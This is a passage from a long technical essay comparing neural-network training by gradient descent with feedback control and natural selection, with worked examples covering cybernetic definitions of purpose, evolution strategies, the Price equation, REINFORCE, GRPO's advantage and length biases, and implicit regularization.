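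An integrator drives the signal it receives to zero, whether or not that signal is the true gradient. Recht's statement that integral control can never give the wrong answer is therefore true only of the received signal, and the nitroglycerin worker's thermometer shows how much a difference between the received signal and the true one can matter. In this example, the faulty loop correctly minimises a different function, L(w) + 0.4w, whose lowest point is at w* − 0.1. An observer could work out this effective objective from where the weights settle.

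Other faults do less harm. If the software doubles every gradient, the signal is still zero at w*, so the resting point doesn't move, though the limit on η drops from 0.5 to 0.25. Random errors that average to zero make the weight fluctuate around w* without shifting its average position, at least on a parabola. An error moves the resting point if it persists where the true gradient is zero. The margins in Rumelhart and colleagues' family-tree experiment had a related effect, since they let the weights settle where the gradient of the squared error was not yet zero.

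### Is training only a calculation?

Some engineers use gradient descent to control physical systems. *Optimization Algorithms as Robust Feedback Controllers* describes controllers that adjust the input to a physical system, measure its output and use the measurement to compute the next gradient. Suppose the output is the input plus an unknown disturbance of 0.5, and the cost is lowest when the output is 10. Someone who solves the problem on paper without knowing about the disturbance sets the input to 10 and gets an output of 10.5. A controller that takes gradient steps from the measured output lowers the input to 9.5, and the output settles at 10. The controller needs an estimate of how strongly the output responds to the input, but it doesn't need to know the disturbance. Power grids are one application, with generator settings as the inputs and customers' demand as the disturbance.

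The physical system also adds delays. In one simulation from the same paper, the cost had two equally good minima, at −1 and 1, and the system responded slowly and with some ringing. From the same starting point, the output settled at one minimum, settled at the other, or diverged, depending only on the strength of the correction.

Ordinary training does not involve such a machine. The examples are in memory before training begins, and anyone with the data, the code, the initial weights and the random seed could in principle calculate the final weights. On this view, there is nothing external to measure, and "feedback" is just another name for arithmetic. Work by control theorists supports this objection. *Optimization Algorithms as Robust Feedback Controllers* classes the offline solution of a problem with known data as "feedforward", another word for open-loop, and Rodríguez Abella and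 colleagues describe training as "an open-loop control design problem".

Neither remark is about how one training step depends on the last. The first is about what happens afterwards, when someone applies the finished answer to the world without checking the result. The second treats the layers of a network as successive moments in time, with the weights steering an example layer by layer towards the right output. After training, the weights don't change in response to the output, so the network carries out a fixed plan. Backpropagation is part of making that plan, and it matches the equations that optimal control uses to find how a small change at one moment would affect the final cost. The process that produces a fixed plan can still use feedback.

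A simple test distinguishes a feedback loop from a calculation without one. If we record every update from a run of gradient descent on the parabola and replay the list from the same starting weight, both runs finish at w*. Now suppose we add 1 to the weight just before the last ten steps of each run, with η = 0.1. The replayed updates leave the weight 1 too high. Live gradient descent leaves it only 0.006 too high, because it computes each gradient at the weight produced by the previous correction. Both runs are calculations, but only live gradient descent is a feedback loop. Being predictable doesn't disqualify it. With a good enough model of the house and the weather, an engineer could calculate in advance everything a thermostat will do, and the thermostat would still be a feedback device.

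This reply also counts many processes other than training as feedback. The ancient method for finding the square root of 9 repeatedly replaces a guess x with the average of x and 9/x. If an error changes the guess from 3 to 4, the next two values are 3.125 and 3.0025. By the same test, this too is a loop that corrects its own errors, so calling training a feedback process adds little to a comparison with natural selection. The objection is also partly right on a practical point. Engineers accept the risk of instability mainly because feedback copes with disturbances that nobody can predict, and training on fixed data has few of these beyond rounding, hardware faults and the luck of the minibatch. The usual reason for taking many small corrective steps is that nobody has a formula that gives the answer directly for a large network.

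## Does gradient descent meet the cybernetic criteria more literally than natural selection?

A definition of feedback that includes the ancient method for finding square roots is too broad to show how training differs from natural selection. The founders of cybernetics used a narrower one. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow tried to make purpose a respectable scientific idea again by tying it to error.

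### Behaviour controlled by its error

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" defines behaviour as any change in a thing relative to its surroundings. Behaviour is active if the thing supplies the energy itself, unlike a thrown stone. Active behaviour is purposeful if we can interpret it as directed at a goal, a final condition in which the thing stands in a definite relation to something else. A clock's behaviour is orderly but not purposeful, because it isn't directed at any final condition. A gun can be used for a purpose, but the purpose isn't intrinsic to it, since anyone can fire it at random. A torpedo that seeks its target is intrinsically purposeful.

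Behaviour can be purposeful without feedback. For example, a snake may strike at a frog so quickly that nothing the frog does can alter the strike. With feedback, signals from the goal change the behaviour while it is under way. Rosenblueth and colleagues reserve "teleological" for purposeful behaviour "controlled by the error of the reaction", meaning the difference between the object's current state and the final state. They treat teleological behaviour as synonymous with behaviour controlled by negative feedback.

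Training a network to predict "mat" after "The cat sat on the" meets the cybernetic criteria well. The present state is the network's probability for each token, p, and the final state is the target, y, which is 1 for "mat" and 0 for every other token. The forward pass acts as the sensor, p − y is the margin of error, and the backward pass and update make the correction. The target enters the calculation at every step, which provides the signals from the goal. The behaviour is also active, because the computer's power supply provides the energy for the change and the error only directs it.

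The 1943 definition describes the error at the output much better than it describes training as a whole, which is a search for a minimum of L. The program adjusts the weights rather than the outputs, so a correction for one example can increase the error on another. There may be no setting of the weights that brings every error to zero, and no signal, including the gradient, measures how far the weights are from the best ones.

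Gradient descent also shares some failures with other feedback systems. Rosenblueth and colleagues imagine a machine that steers towards a moving light, overshoots, turns back too hard and swings ever more widely until it misses. They compare it to patients with cerebellar damage, whose hands shake more and more as they lift a glass of water to their mouths. Gradient descent with too high a learning rate diverges in the same way. They also distinguish a cat, which runs to where the mouse is going to be, from an amoeba, which just follows the source of the stimulus. Plain gradient descent is like the amoeba because it uses only the slope at its current position.

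Natural selection fits the definition less well, though a population can seem to correct an error. Suppose wolves hunt best with legs 80 cm long. If their average leg is 82 cm, wolves with shorter legs leave more offspring and the average falls. If it is 78 cm, the average rises. But nothing stores the number 80 or subtracts it from the length of a wolf's legs. The steam engine's governor also corrects without computing an error.

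Rosenblueth and colleagues wanted to classify behaviour by relating a thing's outputs to its inputs. From the outside, the average value of a trait in a wolf population and a weight near a minimum of the loss look much the same, since both return after a disturbance. So the claim that training is feedback in a more literal sense than selection is about internal structure, which their method ignores.

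### Persistence and plasticity

Later philosophers tried to make the outside view more precise. The philosopher of science Ernest Nagel called goal-directed systems "directively organized", and Tugby (2024) sets out the two tests behind that phrase in *The property of goal-directedness*. A system is plastic with respect to an outcome if it reaches the outcome from different starting points or by different routes. It is persistent if it compensates for disturbances, within some range, that would otherwise prevent the outcome. A falcon passes both tests because it heads for its prey from anywhere in a field and changes course if the prey moves.

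Gradient descent is persistent, since a weight knocked away from the minimum of a parabola returns to it. Whether it is plastic depends on which outcome we choose. In the network with two weights in series, whose output should be 1, training with a small learning rate from a = b = 0.1 ends at a = b = 1, while training from a = 2 and b = 0.1 ends near a = 2.06 and b = 0.49. The weights differ, but the output is correct both times, so training is plastic with respect to the output but not the weights. Even for the output, this holds only from some starting points, since a = 0.1 and b = −0.1 leads to the saddle.

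Natural selection passes the same tests. Eyes have evolved independently many times by different routes, and the wolves' average leg length returns to 80 cm whether it starts above or below that. The biologist Daniel McShea, who uses the same two tests, adds that a larger "field" usually guides a goal-directed thing from outside, as a chemical gradient guides a bacterium towards food. Selection arguably fits this description better than training does, because the forest surrounds the wolves, whereas the loss landscape doesn't exist anywhere in the computer, which only calculates slopes at one point after another.

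Some things that hardly anyone would call goal-directed also pass these tests. Bedau's *Goal-directed systems and the good* gives the example of a marble in a bowl, which reaches the bottom from any side and returns there if pushed. This example is awkward for gradient descent, which textbooks often explain with a rolling ball.

Nagel tried to exclude such cases by requiring that the system's variables be independent of each other except for the connection the system itself creates. If we unhitch a steam engine's governor, any engine speed is compatible with any position of the spinning balls. Training meets this requirement, because without the line of code that updates the weights, any gradient is compatible with any change in them. But Bedau replies that the marble meets it too, since breaking the bowl also breaks the connection between pushing the marble and its return. Requiring the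 system to be complicated doesn't help either, because a complicated pendulum is still only a pendulum. Bedau describes one hung from a balloon on a rubber band, over an electromagnet, with the temperature set by the number of cars on the Golden Gate Bridge.

Taylor (1950) argued in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* that the 1943 definitions were too broad. Taken literally, they imply that a still object shows "behavior" if other things move around it. Taylor also gave the example of a compass needle, which swings back to north after every disturbance. Rosenblueth and Wiener classed the needle as passive, but conceded that it seemed desirable to regard its motion as purposeful.

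Glasersfeld (1990), in *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation*, gives a better reply. The magnetic field alone determines where a compass needle comes to rest, as the wind does for a weathervane. A feedback device compares the signal it receives with an internal reference, so the same signal can have different effects depending on the reference. When a room is at 66°F, a thermostat leaves the furnace off if set to 65°F and turns it on if set to 70°F.

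Training towards stored answers meets that standard, but gradient descent in general does not. On a bare parabola, gradient descent is no better than the compass needle, because the shape of the function determines everything. With stored answers, the same output can lead to opposite corrections. When our model gives "mat" a probability of 0.245, the error is −0.755 if the stored answer is "mat" and +0.245 if it is "sofa". Mathematically, the answers are simply part of the shape of L, but the program does compare its output with them, and an engineer can change an answer while leaving the rest alone, just as someone can turn a thermostat's dial.

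Nagel doubted that the line between goal-directed systems and others always has an objective basis. *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures* (Suppes, 2012) quotes his observation that physicists before Newton regarded falling bodies as goal-directed because they thought each body had a natural place. If Nagel was right, it is more useful to ask what information a process uses than whether it is goal-directed.

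### Corrections before and after a trial

In the small network that predicted "mat", one forward and one backward pass produced ten corrections, each with its own sign and size. The computer calculated them all before it tried any changed weight, whereas natural selection takes effect only after whole animals have lived, bred and died.

Suppose a wolf population consists of four equally common kinds, one for each combination of leg length (1 cm longer or shorter than average) and coat thickness (1 mm thicker or thinner than average). Offspring inherit both traits exactly.

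| Legs | Coat | Offspring, relative to the average |
|---|---|---|
| Long | Thick | 0.99 |
| Long | Thin | 1.03 |
| Short | Thick | 0.97 |
| Short | Thin | 1.01 |

In the next generation, 50.5% of the wolves have long legs, so the average leg is 0.01 cm longer. Only 49% have thick coats, so the average coat is 0.02 mm thinner. Each trait has moved in the right direction, as if it had received its own correction.

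That result depends on which wolves exist. Suppose the only kinds are long-legged wolves with thick coats and short-legged wolves with thin ones. The second kind leaves more offspring, so the average leg becomes 0.01 cm *shorter*. Long legs help, but they decline because they occur only with thick coats. If every wolf had a thick coat, coats could not get thinner until a mutation appeared. A wolf's death doesn't show which trait caused it, whereas gradient descent uses the chain rule to calculate how changing each weight would affect the error.

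The backward pass computes slopes that are exact only for infinitely small changes, and ordinary SGD doesn't check whether a step reduced the loss. If a step overshoots and the loss rises, the algorithm continues from there. Selection doesn't rely on a prediction, because a variant spreads by actually leaving more offspring. Selection also needs no formula connecting traits to results, so it could have improved Adalines even though their hard threshold blocked the chain rule.

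### Evolution strategies

Some engineers train networks in a way that falls between the two. An evolution strategy makes many slightly altered copies of a model, scores each copy as a whole, and moves the original towards the alterations that scored well. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, used one to fine-tune language models with billions of weights, meaning that they adjusted models that were already trained. Each step follows the rule

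w ← w + α · (1/N) Σ_n Z_n ε_n

Here N is the number of copies, ε_n is the random noise that produced copy n, and α acts as the learning rate. Z_n is copy n's score, in standard deviations above or below the group's average.

Our four kinds of wolf show why this works. We can treat legs and coats as two weights and each row of the table as an altered copy, with +1 for a long leg or thick coat and −1 for a short leg or thin coat. Multiplying each copy's score by its alteration and averaging gives 0.01 for the first weight and −0.02 for the second, which are exactly the slopes of the score with respect to those weights. Dividing the scores by their standard deviation changes the length of the step but not its direction. Extremum seeking recovers a slope in much the same way.

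With random noise and few copies, the estimate is very rough. Qiu and colleagues used only 30 copies per step, so each step combined 30 random directions in a space with billions of dimensions. Earlier researchers had used 10,000 or more copies for far smaller networks. Yet 30 were enough for Countdown, a task in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, it can make 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3 with 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. The evolution strategy raised a model with 3 billion weights from 10.0% correct to 60.5%, while reinforcement learning, which used backpropagation, reached 32.5% in its best run. The evolution strategy scored higher than reinforcement learning on all seven models tested. It used the same settings throughout, although the researchers had tuned reinforcement learning separately for each model.

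This weakens the idea that useful training needs an accurate correction for every weight. But the models had already learned from vast amounts of text, so it doesn't show that 30 copies could train a language model from scratch.

Scoring whole models can also be an advantage. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) uses an evolution strategy because the quantity to improve is a relationship between the model's direct answer and a separate answer about its own knowledge. Standard gradient training works on individual examples, which makes such a relationship awkward to train.

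An evolution strategy also has a slightly different objective from gradient descent. Qiu and colleagues note that it optimises the average score of the cloud of copies rather than the score of the model at the centre. Near a minimum with curvature c, copies scattered with standard deviation σ in one weight have an average loss cσ²/2 above the minimum. Of two equally deep valleys, the wider one therefore scores better. Here we can write down the effective objective exactly, as the stated loss averaged over the noise.

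SGD combines a stored reference with a calculated correction for each weight, while evolution strategies separate the two. In the Countdown task, for example, a program stores the target number and scores the answers against it. This comparison produces only a score for each copy of the model, and the correction for each weight is calculated when the scores are combined. Natural selection has neither a stored reference nor a calculated correction.

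### One equation for selection and learning

Someone could still object that SGD and selection differ only in degree, since both are local searches that improve performance through small changes to their current state. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (Frank, 2025) provides the mathematics for this view.

The Price equation, from evolutionary biology, splits the change in a population's average trait θ into two parts:

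Δθ̄ = Cov(w, θ) + E(w Δθ)

In this equation w is relative fitness, the last column of the wolf table, not a weight. The first term is the covariance between fitness and the trait, which is 0.01 for legs and −0.02 for coats. The second is any change between parents and offspring, which is zero in our example because the offspring match their parents exactly.

Frank then rewrites the covariance as M f, where the vector f contains the slopes of fitness with respect to each trait and the matrix M contains the traits' variances and covariances. With all four kinds of wolf, legs and coats vary independently and each has a variance of 1, so the change in each trait equals its slope. With only two kinds, legs and coats also have a covariance of 1. The change in legs is then 1 × 0.01 + 1 × (−0.02) = −0.01, which is why the legs got shorter.

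Now suppose the population gets narrower and narrower until it is a single point. The slopes fitted across the population become derivatives at that point, and a matrix chosen by the engineer can replace the covariances. Setting M to η times the identity matrix, and f to the slopes of performance, gives gradient descent. Frank's full formula is

Δθ = M f + b + ξ

where b includes momentum and ξ includes minibatch noise. Adam fits too, with an M that depends on past gradients. Frank arranges these methods on a spectrum, from those that use information at a single point to those that use a whole population. Minibatches push SGD a little towards the population end.

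Experimental evidence also supports a difference of degree. Qiu and colleagues cite a 2017 experiment on a network with about three million weights. In it, an evolution strategy with a large enough population came close to SGD's performance, so more trials can make up for the lack of a backward pass.

But Frank says that the law is not an empirical hypothesis. The Price equation defines fitness as whatever growth occurred. If lightning killed mostly short-legged wolves, the equation would describe the result just as well. Because it holds for accidents as well as corrections, it can't show that gradient descent or natural selection corrects errors.

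Frank also notes that a learning algorithm typically starts with a performance function and deduces the next state, whereas in natural selection that function is hidden, and the population acquires information about it only through which variants increase. M also differs. An engineer can keep the learning rate as high as needed, but strong selection uses up the variation it depends on, so the response weakens until mutation restores that variation. The two processes can therefore take the same step for different reasons. The shared mathematics supports the claim that both are local searches, but it doesn't show that selection has a stored target.

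### Whose goal is it?

Another objection is that SGD has no goal of its own and only executes an update toward a target the programmer chose. The update rule indeed has no desire for a low loss, though whether the trained model comes to have goals is a separate question. But a thermostat, the standard example of negative feedback, has no desire for a warm room either, and someone else sets its dial. Anyone who rejects SGD on this ground has to reject the thermostat too.

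Philosophers disagree about how much the designer matters. Tugby explains that, for theorists in Nagel's tradition, a designer's intention is neither necessary nor sufficient for directive organisation. A system that came together by accident could have it, and a weapon could be organised to kill innocent people even though its designer never intended that. Glasersfeld accepts that the user sets the reference in an artificial device, but still counts reaching it as a purpose in the mechanism. He also quotes a stricter standard, on which a genuinely purposive system has to construct its own representation of its purpose. Ordinary training fails that test because the data already includes the answers. Natural selection fails it too, because the environment, which Glasersfeld compares to a sculptor's chisel, has no vision of what it is shaping.

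Bedau puts more weight on the users. He argues that the marble in the bowl isn't goal-directed because its return to the bottom has no value for anyone. If people use the same marble to check whether a table is steady, it becomes part of a goal-directed system that includes them. On this account, training has a goal as part of a larger system of engineers and computers. Long legs produced by natural selection clearly benefit the wolf, but it is harder to say whom selection itself benefits.

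### Goals that are never reached

Israel Scheffler raised a different problem for theories that identify goals from behaviour. Suppose a cat crouches in front of a mousehole and no mouse ever comes out. The cat never reaches its goal, so we can't infer the goal from its success. Nor is it enough to say that the cat would have chased a mouse if one had appeared, because it would also have gone after a bowl of cream, and cream wasn't why it was crouching there. Tugby adds the reverse case, in which the cat is after a mouse but would abandon it if its owner produced some salmon.

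Training often falls short of its target too. Softmax never gives "mat" a probability of exactly 1, because that would take an infinitely large logit. Theories of this kind can easily accommodate that shortfall because, as Bedau notes, they require only that a system approach its goal or oscillate around it. The saddle is harder to accommodate, because the two-weight network can stop there with its output wrong by 1 and never improve.

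Even so, we can identify the target without assuming any intention, because the program stores it as a number that the computer subtracts. With the cat, we would have to appeal to its intentions, which are the sort of thing the theory was supposed to explain. Having a stored target is also an advantage over natural selection, because when a species dies out, there is no record of a leg length it was failing to reach.

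The target that the designers wrote into the program can differ, however, from what the loop actually regulates, which only its behaviour shows. Tugby discusses a bird of prey that consistently wounds its prey without killing it. Judged by its behaviour, its goal is to wound. The software fault that adds 0.4 to every gradient raises the same problem. After every disturbance, the weight returns to a value below the one that minimises the stated loss. Persistence and plasticity therefore identify the wrong value as the goal, or at least not the one the designers chose.

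## Is there still an explicit loss in reinforcement learning?

Training on text differs from natural selection in having a stored answer, but developers don't always have one. For a maths problem they may have only the final number, and for a programming task only a set of tests the program must pass. For such tasks they use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and a grader scores them. The training software then changes the weights so that answers with high scores become more probable. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes two common graders: a second network that predicts how people would rate an answer, and a program that checks whether the answer is correct.

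### From a reward to a gradient

Suppose the model is again completing "The cat sat on the", with probabilities of 0.665 for "sofa", 0.245 for "mat" and 0.090 for "moon". This time the training software has no stored answer to subtract. It draws one token at random according to these probabilities and sends it to a grader, which returns a reward of 1 for "mat" and 0 for anything else. Training should raise the expected reward, which is the average over everything the model might answer:

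J(w) = Σ_y π(y) R(y)

Here π(y) is the probability that the model gives answer y, and R(y) is the reward for that answer. In the example, J is 0.245. With three possible answers, a computer could calculate J and its slopes directly. When answers are several hundred tokens long, there are far too many possible answers to do this, so the software has to estimate the slopes from samples.

OpenAI's *Intro to Policy Optimization* derives the estimate in a few lines. The reward for a given answer doesn't depend on the weights, so only π has a slope. The slope of a logarithm is ∇ln π = ∇π/π, which means that ∇π can be replaced by π∇ln π:

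∇J = Σ_y R(y) ∇π(y) = Σ_y π(y) R(y) ∇ln π(y)

The last expression is an average over answers drawn from the model. The software can therefore sample some answers, multiply each one's ∇ln π by its reward, and average the results. This is the policy gradient (the "policy" is the model that chooses the answers), and the simplest algorithm that uses it is called REINFORCE. The grader can be a person or a set of software tests, because it doesn't need to be a formula with slopes.

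If the model picks "mat", the logits get the same correction that p − y gives in ordinary training. If it picks "sofa" or "moon", the reward is zero and there is no correction. The average correction is therefore 0.245 times the ordinary one, which is the gradient of the loss 1 − p_c, where p_c is the probability of the correct answer. So there is still an explicit loss, the probability of a wrong answer, but the software only estimates its gradient.

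A reward carries less information than a target. A reward of zero for "sofa" doesn't show that "mat" was right, so the model has to happen to choose "mat" before it can learn that. This is closer to extremum seeking than to a thermostat, with the random choice of answer replacing the wobble that extremum seeking adds to its input. In a long answer, the same reward often applies to every token, so rewarding a correct solution also makes any mistake within it more probable. The gradient estimates are also noisy, and *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning* (2026) calls high variance a well-known limitation of REINFORCE.

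To reduce the noise, engineers subtract a number b, called a baseline, from every reward. A fixed baseline doesn't change the average correction, because the probabilities of all the answers always add up to 1. This means Σπ∇ln π = ∇Σπ = 0, so the term with b averages to zero.

This makes it hard to say whether the rule corrects errors. With b = 0, right answers become more probable and wrong ones have no effect, which looks like reinforcement of success. With b = 1, right answers have no effect and wrong ones count as −1, which looks like a shortfall from a fixed target of 1. Both versions make the same updates on average.

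### The surrogate loss

Differentiation software needs an expression to differentiate, so programmers give it −R(y) ln π(y), averaged over the sampled answers, with the rewards treated as constants. This expression, which they call the loss, is a surrogate loss, built to have the right gradient at the current parameters. Its value does not measure performance, and OpenAI's guide warns beginners that "The loss function means nothing."

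The cat example shows why. If the model picks "mat", the surrogate is −ln 0.245, or about 1.41. If it picks "sofa", the surrogate is zero, so the wrong answer has the lower "loss". Averaging over many samples doesn't fix this. If training raises the probability of "mat" from 0.245 to 0.5, the expected reward roughly doubles, but the average surrogate rises slightly, from about 0.34 (0.245 × 1.41) to about 0.35 (0.5 × 0.69).

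Minimising the surrogate thoroughly can do harm. When the multiplier is negative, as for a wrong answer when b = 1, the surrogate falls without limit as that answer's probability approaches zero, whatever happens to the other answers. According to OpenAI, minimising the loss this way on a fixed batch usually ruins performance. The gradient is correct only at the weights that produced the batch, so the software has to collect new answers after one or a few steps.

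### Grading on a curve

One popular way to choose the baseline is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. The model answers the same question several times, and each answer's score, called its advantage, is its distance from the group's average reward in standard deviations:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

Suppose the model completes the cat sentence four times with "mat", "sofa", "sofa" and "mat". The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 1. Their mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. The surrogate loss is

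−¼ Σ_i A_i π(y_i)/π_old(y_i)

where π_old is the probability at the time of sampling. Before the first update the weights haven't changed, so every ratio is 1 and the loss is −¼(1 − 1 − 1 + 1) = 0. The gradient is not zero. Its slopes at the logits are +0.5 for "sofa", −0.5 for "mat" and 0 for "moon". If we could adjust the logits directly, a step of size 1 would lower "sofa" from 2 to 1.5 and raise "mat" from 1 to 1.5, and the probability of "mat" would rise from 0.245 to 0.450.

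Replacing the ratio with ln π(y_i) would give the same gradient but a loss of 0.5 instead of 0. The loss value confuses people who expect it to measure progress. In the forum thread *Huggingface trl GRPO loss is always zero*, a user reported a training loss stuck at zero even though the rewards and the gradient were not.

"Moon" gets no correction here because it was never sampled, though ordinary training would have pushed it down too. The rewards matter only relative to each other. Rewards of 0.2, 0, 0 and 0.2 would produce the same four advantages, so a mediocre answer among bad ones gets the same advantage as a perfect one.

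In that respect GRPO is closer to selection among variants than text prediction is. Long legs spread among wolves if long-legged wolves leave more offspring than average, even if that average is low. Similarly, an answer becomes more probable if it scores above the average for the sampled answers to the same question. GRPO's variants are answers from one set of weights, whereas an evolution strategy compares altered copies of the model. Unlike natural selection, GRPO uses a backward pass.

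### When every answer fails

If all four answers are "sofa", every reward equals the group's average and every advantage is zero. Programs add a tiny number to the standard deviation to avoid dividing zero by zero. The model gets no correction, even though all four answers are wrong. The same happens when all four are right, but then it does no harm.

As *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) points out, the grader's verdicts in such a group are valid, but the update extracts nothing from them, and the loss curve doesn't show it. If the model answers correctly with probability p, the chance that a group of G answers is uniform is

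p^G + (1 − p)^G

For p = 0.25 and G = 4 this is about 32%. In practice the share can be much higher, because questions differ in difficulty. If a model always solved a quarter of the questions and never solved the rest, its average would still be 25%, but every group would be uniform. Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, logged 800 groups of four while training a model with 9 billion weights on school maths problems. Every answer was wrong in 55% of the groups and right in another 14.5%, so 69% of the groups provided no training signal. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) reports that this share reached 85% at the worst point of one run.

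Nie and colleagues then replaced the group's average with a fixed reference, so that every right answer counts as +1 and every wrong one as −1. In our example, four "sofas" would lower the logit of "sofa" and raise the others. A step of size 1 would raise the probability of "mat" from 0.245 to 0.352, even though none of the four samples was "mat", but it would also raise the probability of "moon" from 0.090 to 0.111.

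| Answers per question | Accuracy with the group average | Accuracy with the fixed reference |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 28.4% | 73.8% |
| 8 | 81.7% | 85.8% |

The model's accuracy was 25.5% before training, so with groups of four, the group average achieved almost nothing in the experiment's 200 steps. With groups of eight, it did nearly as well as the fixed reference, so the method itself isn't broken. For any one question, the two methods push in the same direction on average. At p = 0.25 and G = 4, the average push is only about 1.4 times as strong with the fixed reference. Nie and colleagues consider this too little to explain the gap, which they attribute to the share of groups that produce any correction. The evidence comes mostly from one model and one set of problems.

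The fixed reference is not a set point either, because a correct answer still counts as +1 and so the error signal doesn't disappear when the model succeeds. With the group average, the signal disappears both when the model succeeds and when it fails completely.

### What GRPO favours

Dividing by the standard deviation changes which improvements count most. If a question has a success rate of p, the standard deviation of its rewards is √(p(1 − p)). With large groups, the average correction for that question is therefore

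∇p / √(p(1 − p))

This is the gradient of 2 arcsin(√p), not of p. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) shows that the choice of advantage determines the objective. REINFORCE maximises the average probability of a correct answer, while GRPO maximises something close to the average of arcsin(√p).

Average correctness and the arcsine objective can rank the same changes to the weights differently. Suppose one change would raise the success rate on question A from 50% to 60%, and another would raise it on question B from 1% to 8%. The first adds more correct answers, but the second adds almost twice as much to the arcsine objective. The arcsine objective is the effective objective here, and we can write it down even though no line of the program contains an arcsine.

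In *On the Hidden Objective Biases of Group-based Reinforcement Learning*, Fontana, Simoni and colleagues (2026) look for further departures by writing ten methods, including several versions of GRPO, as special cases of one formula and proving what the updates do. They derive their results mathematically and don't measure trained models, so they establish the direction of a bias but not how much it changes a model.

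One bias comes from answer length. The original GRPO averages over the tokens of each answer, so each token in a 100-token answer has a weight of 1/100. Suppose all four answers to a maths question begin with the same word, and the two correct answers are 100 tokens long and the two wrong ones 400. The opening word has no bearing on which answers are right, and with equal weights its four corrections would cancel. With GRPO's weights, they add up to 2/100 − 2/400 = 0.015, so the word becomes more probable. If the correct answers were the long ones, it would become less probable. The weighting also favours short answers among the correct ones and long answers among the wrong ones, because a long wrong answer receives a smaller penalty per token.

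Engineers can remove this bias or choose a different one. According to Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, the manual for a popular training program, the program no longer divides by each answer's length. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) describes training with 128 questions per batch, 8 or 16 answers to each question, and equal weight for every token. Long correct answers are therefore reinforced more in total, and long wrong ones are penalized more. This effect was intended, on the reasoning that a model gains more from learning to write longer solutions.

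Fontana and colleagues also show that multiplying all the rewards by a constant may have no effect. AdamW, the usual optimiser for GRPO, rescales the slopes as Adam does, which cancels the constant. Rewards of 0, 50 and 100 produce practically the same updates as rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1. The constant does matter if the loss includes a penalty for moving away from the original model, because larger rewards then outweigh the penalty. It also matters if the slopes are so small that the small number Adam adds to avoid dividing by zero becomes significant.

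Their third result concerns training that reuses a batch for several updates. GRPO uses clipping to keep the model from moving too far from the weights that produced the answers. Clipping sets the gradient to zero once the ratio π/π_old has moved more than a set amount, typically 20%, in the desired direction. After the large step in our example, the ratio is 1.84 for "mat" and 0.68 for "sofa", so the gradient for both is now zero. But the weights keep moving because AdamW has momentum. With common settings, the first step after clipping is still about 92% as large as the one before, and the fifth is about two-thirds as large. This can't happen when each batch is used for a single update, which is Hugging Face's default.

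### A loop through the model's own answers

In ordinary training, the examples are in memory before the first step, which is why some control theorists regard it as an open-loop calculation. In reinforcement learning, the training data don't exist until the current weights produce them. After the GRPO step in our example, the model picks "mat" 45% of the time instead of 24.5%, so the next batch contains different answers and different rewards. The correction changes what the grader measures next, as heat from a furnace changes the next temperature reading. If the grader is a person or a test on real equipment, the loop passes through the outside world. In this respect reinforcement learning is feedback in a more literal sense than text prediction, even though its error signal is less literally an error. (Whether the trained model itself comes to seek reward is a separate question.)

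Because the feedback depends on the model's own answers, it is also weak where the model performs worst. In text prediction, a correct token with a probability of 1% has an error of −0.99. With REINFORCE and no baseline, the average push on that token's logit is only about 0.01 (0.01 × 0.99), because the model so rarely produces it. At 50%, the average push is 0.25. Each success makes the model more likely to produce the correct token again. This positive feedback accelerates improvement at first, and improvement then slows as the probability approaches 1.

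Training a model on answers it generates also introduces delay. Lambert notes that a reasoning model may need 10,000 to more than 100,000 tokens for one answer, so waiting for the slowest answer leaves expensive processors idle. Many systems therefore generate answers and update weights at the same time on separate machines, so some answers come from slightly outdated weights.

Even with identical weights, the software that generates answers and the software that trains the model can calculate slightly different probabilities. Suppose the generating software gives "sofa", "mat" and "moon" probabilities of 0.70, 0.22 and 0.08, while the training software still calculates 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. If every answer counted as +1, the pushes on the logits should average to zero, since no answer is better than another. Instead they average +0.035, −0.025 and −0.010, the differences between the two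 sets of probabilities. This drift moves the weights for reasons unrelated to performance, as did the software fault that added 0.4 to every gradient. Subtracting the group's average cancels the drift at the first token of an answer, but not necessarily at later tokens, because answers that start well have a positive average advantage. Lambert describes a remedy that calculates the expected drift at each token and subtracts it.

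## What does the error signal leave undecided?

A feedback loop corrects only the errors it measures. If a thermostat set to 65°F reads the average temperature of two rooms, it will leave the furnace off whether both rooms are at 65 or one is at 55 and the other at 75. Training has the same limitation on a much larger scale. A network can have billions of weights, and many different settings of them may fit the training data equally well.

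### Many settings with zero error

Take a model with two inputs and two weights, whose output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. The training set is a single example with inputs x = (1, 2) and correct answer 5, so the loss is

L(w) = ½(5 − w₁ − 2w₂)²

This is zero wherever w₁ + 2w₂ = 5, which is a whole line of settings, including (5, 0), (1, 2) and (−1, 3).

If e is the current error, 5 − w₁ − 2w₂, one step of gradient descent adds ηe to w₁ and 2ηe to w₂. The second weight always moves twice as far as the first, so 2w₁ − w₂ never changes. From (0, 0) with η = 0.1, the first step moves the weights to (0.5, 1). Each step halves the error, and the weights approach (1, 2). From (3, 0), they approach (3.4, 0.8) instead.

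Both times, gradient descent goes to the point on the line nearest to where it started. When it starts from zero, that point is the zero-error setting with the smallest sum of squared weights, called the minimum-norm solution. This is called implicit regularization because no term in L penalises large weights.

If a fault then moved the weights from (1, 2) to (3, 1), gradient descent would not bring them back, because the error there is also zero. Training is persistent with respect to the output for this example, but not the position on the line.

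Sometimes this freedom is harmless, as in the earlier network with two weights in series, where all the zero-error settings give the same output for every possible input. Here the settings on the line agree about the training example and disagree about others, such as x = (2, −1):

| Training method | Final weights | Output for (2, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent from (0, 0) | (1, 2) | 0 |
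| Gradient descent from (3, 0) | (3.4, 0.8) | 6 |
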